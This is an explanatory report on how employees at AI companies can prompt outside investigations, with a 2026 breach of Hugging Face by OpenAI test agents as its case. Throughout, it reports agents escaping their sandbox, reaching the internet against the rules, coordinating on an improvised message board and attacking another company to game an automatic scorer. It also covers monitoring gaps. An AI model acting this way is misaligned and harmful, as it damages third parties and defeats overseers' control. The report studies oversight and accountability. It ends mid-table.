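# Can employees of AI companies bring about outside investigations? Internal whistleblowing, worker pressure and their limits

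## What would it mean for employees to bring about an outside investigation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for storing and sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was running these agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards on its public products to see what the models could do at full strength, and it meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, reached the internet through it, and also used it as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt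 (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on that board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had tasks with no solution, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led its security staff to the agents, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Within three months, OpenAI had let outside researchers examine part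 of what happened, a Senate subcommittee and California's attorney general had opened inquiries, and OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on investigating the hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

The hack was an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system or its developer causes, or nearly causes, harm that the company did not intend. In an outside investigation, people whom the company does not employ examine an incident or a decision. Several such investigations followed the hack. Whether insiders brought them about depends on what they knew, whom they could tell, and what would have happened if they had kept quiet.

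### What staff know

People inside OpenAI saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded the package service until it failed on 4 July. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents set up the board from which they attacked Hugging Face. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand that a message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted earlier on some of these signals.

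This shows that the relevant knowledge was inside OpenAI, not that an employee raised a concern and a superior ignored it. The logs were on OpenAI's machines, and the staff who ran the tests were best placed to interpret them. Even the outside researchers had to ask OpenAI staff for data and for an explanation of how colleagues had put it together.

Two years earlier, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made the general version of this point in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak duties to share it with governments. They also argued that until governments oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. All four signatories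 who then worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had apologised for exit papers that, as LawAI describes them, would in effect have barred former employees indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

Hilton and colleagues also noted that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly concern illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law. A decision to let a risky test continue, for example, may be reckless but lawful. A nurse who finds false bills or an engineer who finds a forged safety certificate can point to the rule that somebody broke. An AI researcher who thinks a model is too poorly monitored to run often has only their own judgment to offer, and equally skilled colleagues may disagree.

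### Where a concern can go

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the company. Employees can also use worker pressure, which means trying to change a decision without reporting anything new, through argument, letters, organising, protest or resignation. The two often go together, but a report needs a recipient, and the possible recipients vary widely in how independent they are of the company.

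OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a good guide to the nearer ones. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Its gaps are therefore unlikely to come from one employer's carelessness.

The nearest person an employee can take a concern to is a manager, who can often deal with it the same day by pausing a test or asking for another safeguard. OpenAI prefers that staff settle safety questions this way, during ordinary research and product work, because judging them takes so much context. It expects managers to pass serious matters up. But a manager who thinks the concern is mistaken, or that the deadline is more pressing, can choose not to act, and the concern then goes no further unless the employee takes it to someone else.

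The employee can turn next to the compliance office, which at OpenAI also runs an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. If an employee alleges misconduct, such as breaking the law or company policy, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. If the employee raises a safety concern, compliance staff consult experts in the company and check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can then escalate the matter to senior leadership or the board, or stop there if they conclude that the right people have already decided. OpenAI states in the policy that this second process is not a formal investigation.

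A board committee has power over managers. At OpenAI, this is the Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the company's review of the hack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the company's restructuring, reads the restructuring agreements as allowing the committee to require measures that reduce risk. Directors could therefore order a change or ask outsiders to investigate. But under the written procedure, an employee's concern reaches them only if compliance staff or senior leaders choose to pass it on, and the directors may also decide that management is right. Managers, hotlines, compliance offices and board committees are all internal reporting channels, and in each one the person who can close the matter answers to the company.

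The closest recipient outside the company is an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Its researchers can understand technical evidence that most officials could not, and they can publish what they find. They cannot order a company to do anything, and a company can end their access. Going to METR is also risky for the employee. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Among outside bodies, its policy promises that employees can report freely only to public authorities, and METR is not one. Even staff whose work includes talking to evaluators may find it hard to tell what is allowed. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and one of the three researchers it fired. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the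 company dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI maintains that all three mishandled sensitive information.

Regulators, prosecutors and legislators can demand evidence, which people closer to the company cannot. OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to such bodies without notifying it, and points them to the California attorney general's hotline, which accepts reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. But these officials have limited time and their own priorities. A prosecutor needs a law that the company may have broken. A congressional committee investigates largely what its chair wants, so its priorities can shift when the chair changes. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take over both houses, and with them the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027.

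The last route is the press, or a public post that serves the same purpose. A journalist can bring a concern to officials, customers and rival companies at once, but cannot compel any of them to act. An editor may also decline the story. Employees take the greatest personal risk with this route because OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct. Even the European rules that OpenAI summarises for its staff in Europe protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

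An employee does not have to try these recipients in order. Hilton and colleagues wanted companies to set up an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that staff should use such a process before going public, if one existed.

### Who sets the terms

If a concern leads to an outside inquiry, how much the inquiry can uncover depends heavily on who decides which dates, systems and questions the investigators may examine.

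When a company or its board hires a law firm to investigate, the client defines the question, pays for the work and usually controls the findings. OpenAI's board commissioned such an inquiry after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then had to take him back. The investigators concluded in March 2024 that his "conduct did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. That is a serious flaw in an inquiry into the head of a company, because employees who give evidence work for the person under investigation. Technical consultants can be in a similar position. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the Hugging Face hack, but wrote and published the account itself.

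An invited investigation gives the outsiders more independence, because they write their own report, yet the company can still set the terms or refuse entry altogether. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the hack belongs here. The researchers took no payment and published under their own names, on a scope and under redaction rights that OpenAI had secured beforehand. (Redwood Research is another AI safety organisation.)

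A compelled investigation does not depend on the company's consent. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of the hack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had already sent the company sixteen questions and a demand for records, due on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley's letter was a request, but it came from a body that can resort to a subpoena. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that European officials plan formal proceedings against OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. However,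 officials can pursue only what their legal powers cover. The European AI Act exempts some research activity, and the hack happened during internal research.

An employee who helps to obtain a narrow, invited inquiry may also contribute to a broader one. Hawley relied on the METR and Redwood findings about the scale of the attack, then used the limits on the researchers' access to argue for his own investigation. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he complained that the researchers had been unable to query the model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before Hawley's subcommittee three weeks later.

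### Whether staff made the difference

How much employees had to do with an outside investigation depends on whether they asked for it, whether it happened, whether it would probably have happened without them, and whether the investigators could find and publish what mattered.

If staff ask for an inquiry and one follows, that does not show that their request caused it. After the hack, many other people also wanted answers. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that it was involved. By 24 July AI executives were publicly demanding more detail, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had promised a review with external advisers. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and said he had asked OpenAI's leaders to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical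 transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July. Under that much pressure, the company would probably have admitted some outside reviewer whatever its employees wanted. It is much less certain that it would have chosen these reviewers and shown them unredacted records of the agents' reasoning. Sympathetic staff could have influenced those decisions in ways that no public document records.

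The Senate inquiry is a less clear case. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggested that lawmakers were responding partly to him. But Hawley's six-page letter is dated 9 September and draws on findings that METR and Redwood had published two weeks before, so the senator's office had very likely started on it before Coxon's announcement. Coxon may have added urgency or brought the inquiry more attention, but he was probably not the reason for it.

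The last question is whether the investigation found and published what mattered, because employees may get an investigation that doesn't cover their complaint. An employee who complains that managers saw the warning signs and carried on wants the managers investigated, but METR and Redwood had agreed to study the agents. Their scope did not include when OpenAI learned of the behaviour or how well it responded. The public learned from OpenAI's own technical report that responders let the June test continue. Staff can affect what an investigation finds even if they had no part in starting it. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI researchers to explain the data and to supply more when the first selection proved too thin. An investigator who meets only guarded or frightened staff will learn less from the same files.

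## What can internal reporting do, and where does it stop?

Employees who notice a danger at work usually tell someone at the company first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, showing that the insider had first gone to the company in 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblower cases in 2021. AIWI expects the share to be at least as high in AI, where staff know much more than regulators do. Starting inside is also practical when the danger is a test that is running now, because only people who work for the company can stop it today.

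### From the report to the decision

Suppose an OpenAI employee thinks that new models are being tested with too little monitoring and that their manager has dismissed the concern. Under the policy OpenAI has used since January 2026, the employee can write to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024. Contractors can do the same, although OpenAI asks them to try their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Someone who reports anonymously can still answer questions that compliance staff send through the line, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them.

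Compliance staff then have to classify the report, and their decision matters a great deal. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Its list of safety concerns includes weak monitoring, gaps in red-teaming (the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave) and even noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. So the employee in this example has raised a safety concern, unless they can point to someone who broke a policy on purpose.

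OpenAI handles a misconduct report much like an ordinary workplace investigation. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest, and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. The investigator establishes the facts, judges whether anyone broke a rule, and discusses the findings with human resources. The investigator also takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" and agrees with that manager on the outcome and any discipline. The person who complained should get an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, compliance staff may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

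The procedure for safety concerns has none of those deadlines, and OpenAI promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. The review covers only whether the right people are deciding with enough information. If the executives in charge of testing have already read the warning and chosen to carry on because of a launch date, compliance staff could therefore close the report and would have followed the procedure correctly.

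This design is defensible because researchers often disagree about how much monitoring is enough. If a company opened a formal investigation whenever one of them lost the argument, staff would soon treat their colleagues' judgement calls as offences. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. That is good advice for most technical disagreements, but it works badly when the complaint is that a deadline determined the decision, because managers under deadline pressure seldom think their own reasoning was unsound.

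OpenAI's procedure is weakest for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI found no separate route for these complaints, although California's law on frontier AI requires one. It also found no way to appeal, and could not tell how independent the compliance team is of the legal department, human resources and the executives. Independence from the legal department matters because a company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person who confides in them. OpenAI's promise not to share a reporter's identity outside the authorised team without consent appears only in the appendix for European staff. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may have unwritten arrangements, but an employee deciding whether to report a vice-president can hardly rely on them.

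OpenAI's policy is still much better than the one it replaced. The old document ran to three pages and contained no commitment to tell reporters anything. By AIWI's count the new one meets, at least in part, 8 of the 13 recommendations that the group had made, including 3 of the 5 that it considered critical. (OpenAI told the group that it had begun the revision before it received them.)

### The other companies

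Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that the company had not made public. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for many employers. According to an Anthropic employee, the form is open to anyone with the link, so a person could fill it in from a home computer or after leaving the company. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time of publication was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the officer go to the company's president instead. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has written down what happens when a complaint is about the person who runs the process, though the substitute is another senior executive.

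According to AIWI, outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more routes for employees, an emergency alert for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The main limit of the anonymous channel is that it exists to report breaches of rules that Anthropic itself writes. If the company drops a commitment, no longer following it is not a breach.

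For the other developers, most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published the replies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). All four claimed that the people who handle reports can open an investigation on their own, even into senior management, and can hire outside experts without permission. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer.

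They differed more on the details. xAI's policy explicitly covered only violations of law, which would leave out most of the risks that worry AI researchers. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical protection for the reporter's identity, set no deadlines, and did not list the board as a place to report. Google DeepMind described the most generous terms of the four. A reporter can go to a board member or committee, and should hear back within 7 days, get an update within 30 and get an outcome within 90. If the company misses those dates, the reporter can escalate inside or outside it.

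It is hard to know how far to trust such answers. When asked for its public policy, Google DeepMind pointed to Google's general code of conduct and said that it also had internal policies. OpenAI, answering before its 2026 revision, chose the option for "full" protection of staff who disclose to outsiders. The question mentioned accredited journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, but OpenAI's note beside the answer said that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies. Anyone could spot this discrepancy because OpenAI had published the policy, but nobody outside Google can check Google DeepMind's 90-day figure in the same way.

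This reasoning is behind Publish Your Policies, a campaign that AIWI started in July 2025 with more than 35 organisations, academics and former AI company employees as signatories. The campaign asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and then figures on how their reporting channels perform, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often people who report suffer retaliation. Of the six companies the campaign follows, only OpenAI had published a policy when it began, and Anthropic became the second. By December 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had still published nothing or only fragments.

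No company had met the second request. Anthropic has come closest. It has promised to monitor and review how its channel works, and it has informally shared some usage information in a review with METR. Publishing a policy without results invites suspicion, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggested that OpenAI's policy might be partly public relations, since it appeared after the row over the company's exit agreements. Figures on the policy's use would help settle that question.

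An internal channel also works only if employees know about it and trust it, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The campaign's organisers interviewed current and former staff of AI companies and reported that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected that using it would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. The organisers did not say how many people they interviewed, and employees who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably warier than their colleagues.

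AIWI and Coventry University have since opened an anonymous survey asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report, which should at least provide counts rather than anecdotes, though the respondents will be volunteers, not a random sample. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* offers more limited evidence. It describes research in which engineers recognised ethical risks in their work but workplace culture kept them from acting. The researchers concluded that companies and regulators put too much effort into formal documents and too little into daily matters, such as whether anyone gets credit for careful testing. They intend to check this with a larger survey.

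### The warnings before the Hugging Face hack

The example of the employee worried about monitoring comes from a real case. On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the hack, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well documented, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards rests on the employees' word.

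Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised similar worries for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage daily safety work. They said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He conceded "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. He did not dispute the emails in the remarks the newspaper printed. A reporting channel can at most get a report to the people with the power to act, and the employees had already reached those people and been turned down.

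It is also doubtful that the compliance team would have helped, since the executives had already received the warning and made their choice. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. If compliance staff had passed a complaint about those decisions to senior leadership, it could well have gone to one of the men who had made them.

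OpenAI later provided some evidence that better monitoring might have prevented the hack, so the two employees seem to have been worried about the right thing. In the original tests, the models ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company ran its new monitoring systems over a replay of the breach, and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay makes monitoring look more effective than it is, because the engineers know what kind of attack they are looking for. Still, 30 hours is a long time compared with the 13 hours in which the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

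Two other episodes were a different sort of failure. On-call staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, and another team had noticed the internet access in May. OpenAI has not described anyone dissenting in either episode. The people who saw the signals could have acted on them or pressed others to act, but apparently did not think them serious enough.

A hotline cannot catch that, because it works only if someone is alarmed. A fixed rule might have caught it, such as one that stops a test after any unauthorised internet access until someone outside the team has reviewed it. The responders would then not have had to judge for themselves how dangerous the agents were.

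Other accounts suggest that launch dates had put pressure on safety work at OpenAI for some time. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* summarises an essay in which he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint has some credibility because he ran part of the process he was criticising, but it concerns the general pace of work and does not establish that a particular launch was unsafe.

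In a letter to Sam Altman, the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan wrote that in 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this and corrected itself only after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and reporters followed up.

Outsiders who reported flaws in OpenAI's security had a similar experience, which suggests that distrust of employees was not the whole problem. Researchers at the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July. According to DT Next, Stuckey told them it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a serious flaw through the company's official programme. The report sat there until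 he wrote to Stuckey and to friends on the staff, after which people responded quickly. Personal contacts often work better than forms in any organisation, but someone who wants to stay anonymous cannot use them.

The two employees' emails did not lead to an investigation at the time, but they mattered later as a dated record of what executives had been told. On 31 August OpenAI answered a letter about the hack from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. Its answer did not mention the warnings, according to a second letter that Casar and other House Democrats sent on 29 October, which Constantin describes. The lawmakers had learned of the warnings from the newspaper. A written warning can therefore still help an investigator even if managers reject it. Unlike an unrecorded conversation, it can be requested by date and recipient, once someone outside the company knows it exists.

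### The Aschenbrenner memo

If executives refuse, the obvious next step is to go to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner tried this in 2023. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its models or key technical secrets.

Aschenbrenner told his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He first showed the memo to some colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it useful. A few weeks later, after a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, who then pressed the company's leaders about security. Within days, those leaders made clear they were unhappy with him for going to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said someone in that department called it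 racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. By his account, the supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures. He had checked it for sensitive material and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he considered normal practice at the company. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He said the company also told him outright that it had fired him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

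An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the incident in question, and informed the board, before he joined. Aschenbrenner places the incident after he wrote the memo, so the two sides may be describing different events.

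Nobody outside OpenAI can settle why it fired him without the personnel file. Both explanations could be true, since a company can have a real rule about confidential documents and enforce it more strictly against someone who has embarrassed its leaders. His account suggests that the memo led directors to ask management hard questions, which no email to management could have done, and that his trouble followed from this. OpenAI's current policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which on its face would cover such a memo. But employees still have no written route to the directors that avoids the people they might be complaining about.

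### Do internal systems work elsewhere?

Internal reporting systems seem to make a difference in other industries. The strongest evidence is a 2020 paper by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They used hotline records from NAVEX, the firm that Anthropic uses, covering more than a million reports from roughly a thousand US-listed companies. They compared companies whose staff filed many reports with similar companies whose staff filed few, and looked at what happened to each over the following years.

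Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid out smaller sums. In their summary for *Harvard Business Review*, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of the internal reporting system, a large but not extraordinary difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. Their explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before they end up in court.

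The study cannot show that the reports caused the improvement. A well-run company may both have a hotline that people trust and give people fewer reasons to sue. The researchers allowed for differences such as size and industry, but they could not measure everything that makes a company well run. Even so, if staff use a hotline only where managers already listen, then getting managers to listen matters most, and the finding is still a reason not to treat a quiet hotline as good news.

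The result is harder to apply to AI risks that no rule forbids. Stubben and Welch measured success by lawsuits and fines, which a company can usually face only if it has broken a rule or a contract. A manager who hears of false bills has a selfish reason to act, since the company will pay if a prosecutor hears of them first. Acting on a warning about poor monitoring delays a launch, which costs the company money at once. Ignoring the warning may cost the company nothing, or the harm may fall on somebody else, as it did on Hugging Face.

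Another difficulty is that some complaints involve much greater harm than others. A hotline that resolves 95 of 100 complaints, all 95 about harassment or expenses, is doing well and will look good in a study of lawsuits. But if one of the other five was about an agent that could break into another company's servers, the resolution rate is a poor measure of how safe the company is. Findings from ordinary industry should apply better to AI companies as governments attach penalties to AI incidents, because ignoring a warning then becomes expensive.

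Stubben and Welch studied what happens to companies, but an employee deciding whether to speak will care at least as much about what happens to the employee. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, takes this as a reason for great caution about company channels. But the figure partly reflects how common internal reporting is. If nearly everyone who speaks up tells the company first, so will nearly everyone who suffers retaliation. Measuring the risk would also require the number of people who reported internally and came to no harm, which nobody collects. A more convincing reason for caution is that an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about, and an employee who reports internally under their own name reveals both the report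 and who made it.

Successful internal reports are also missing from the records. When a manager pauses a test after an employee raises a concern, no journalist writes about it and the employee has no reason to go further. AIWI reviewed six whistleblowing cases in the technology industry in which the insider's name is public, and all six insiders had tried internal channels before they went outside. One was Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after executives blocked the publication of research that her manager had approved. We cannot use these cases to estimate how often internal channels fail, because they exclude people whose concerns were resolved internally.

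Successful internal reporting occasionally becomes public. On 28 September 2026, according to DT Next, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Executives had reportedly overridden this kind of warning a few months earlier. By September, though, OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry and several state attorneys general, so its managers had reasons to listen that they had lacked in the spring.

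## How did outsiders come to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and how independent were they?

When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it promised to investigate alongside Hugging Face and share more once it had finished, but did not mention independent researchers. Eight days later, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research began work in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. The public knows a good deal about the terms the three worked under and who had been demanding answers, but much less about what OpenAI's employees did to bring the researchers in.

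### From the announcement to the invitation

OpenAI said little in the first few days. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating. By the next day, several prominent people were pressing it for more information, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail about the hack and about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at a rival, Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. Greenblatt posted 13 points he thought OpenAI should explore, including whether the two models involved had colluded.

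These were mainly requests for information, and OpenAI could have met them with the technical report that it promised on 24 July.

On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI already knew METR well. In May, METR had published a review of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July. The terms were detailed enough that the talks had very likely started before METR published its proposal, though neither side has said who approached whom.

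Unlike the other critics, Hugging Face had its own evidence. The Record quoted its chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had meant no harm, but his company's servers held records of the attack, and it did not need OpenAI's permission to publish them. Hugging Face released a detailed technical account on 29 July, when OpenAI's latest update consisted of seven bullet points (Forlini 2026). OpenAI announced the METR and Redwood inquiry the same day. The timing may be a coincidence, but OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's account and knew it was coming.

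Lawmakers seem to have acted too late to influence the invitation, which was decided on in July. Senator Hawley wrote in September. Greg Casar's first letter had reached OpenAI by the end of August, but nothing connects it to the July decision. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called for mandatory incident reporting in an interview published after both reports.

### What OpenAI's staff did

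The most direct evidence about employees comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the scope of METR's work had at times caused friction inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later fired, said he had raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI then allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

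So at least one employee argued for a wider inquiry, and an executive had a commercial reason to keep it narrow. Korbak's objection makes sense only if METR was already coming or likely to come, so it does not show that he or anyone else on the staff suggested inviting METR. No one has published the objection or said when he made it. If he made it before 29 July, he may or may not have improved the original agreement. If he made it later, he may have helped bring about the extra access that METR received in August. He may also have been right about the problem but had no influence on how it was fixed.

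Employees did affect the inquiry once it was under way. On 7 August, Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft warning that the roughly 285 agent transcripts they had received seemed to contain only a minority of the activity behind the attack. They had picked 15 messages about the attack from the agents' message board and could find which agent wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had about 30% of the activity. On 12 August, it sent them this result and invited them to come back and examine a more complete set.

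Somebody at OpenAI therefore did the work that confirmed how inadequate the company's own selection of evidence was. This contribution is better documented than Korbak's objection, but it was ordinary technical work and involved no protest. The company itself shared it with the investigators. Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to the investigators in some depth, and one of them examined about 18.8 million stored entries that the investigators had not received, to check that they contained no further messages. We do not know whether these people wanted a broader inquiry or were just doing a task their managers had given them.

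### The terms and the three visits

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigators: which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resemble questions in METR's own proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

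The question was reasonable. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But this was the only question about what caused the behaviour, and it concerned the test. How OpenAI had trained the models was outside the investigation's scope.

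OpenAI also set the period the investigators would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. It told them that an agent had first gained administrator access to the company's package service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one earlier transcript. This explains why some journalists described the scope as a single week.

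The three could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they had to ask for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. This covered computing rather than salaries, so it is a weak reason to distrust the findings, but it shows how much the inquiry depended on OpenAI's continuing help.

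OpenAI had planned a visit of two days. The investigators eventually spent six days there, over three visits.

| Visit | Main records available | State of the inquiry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
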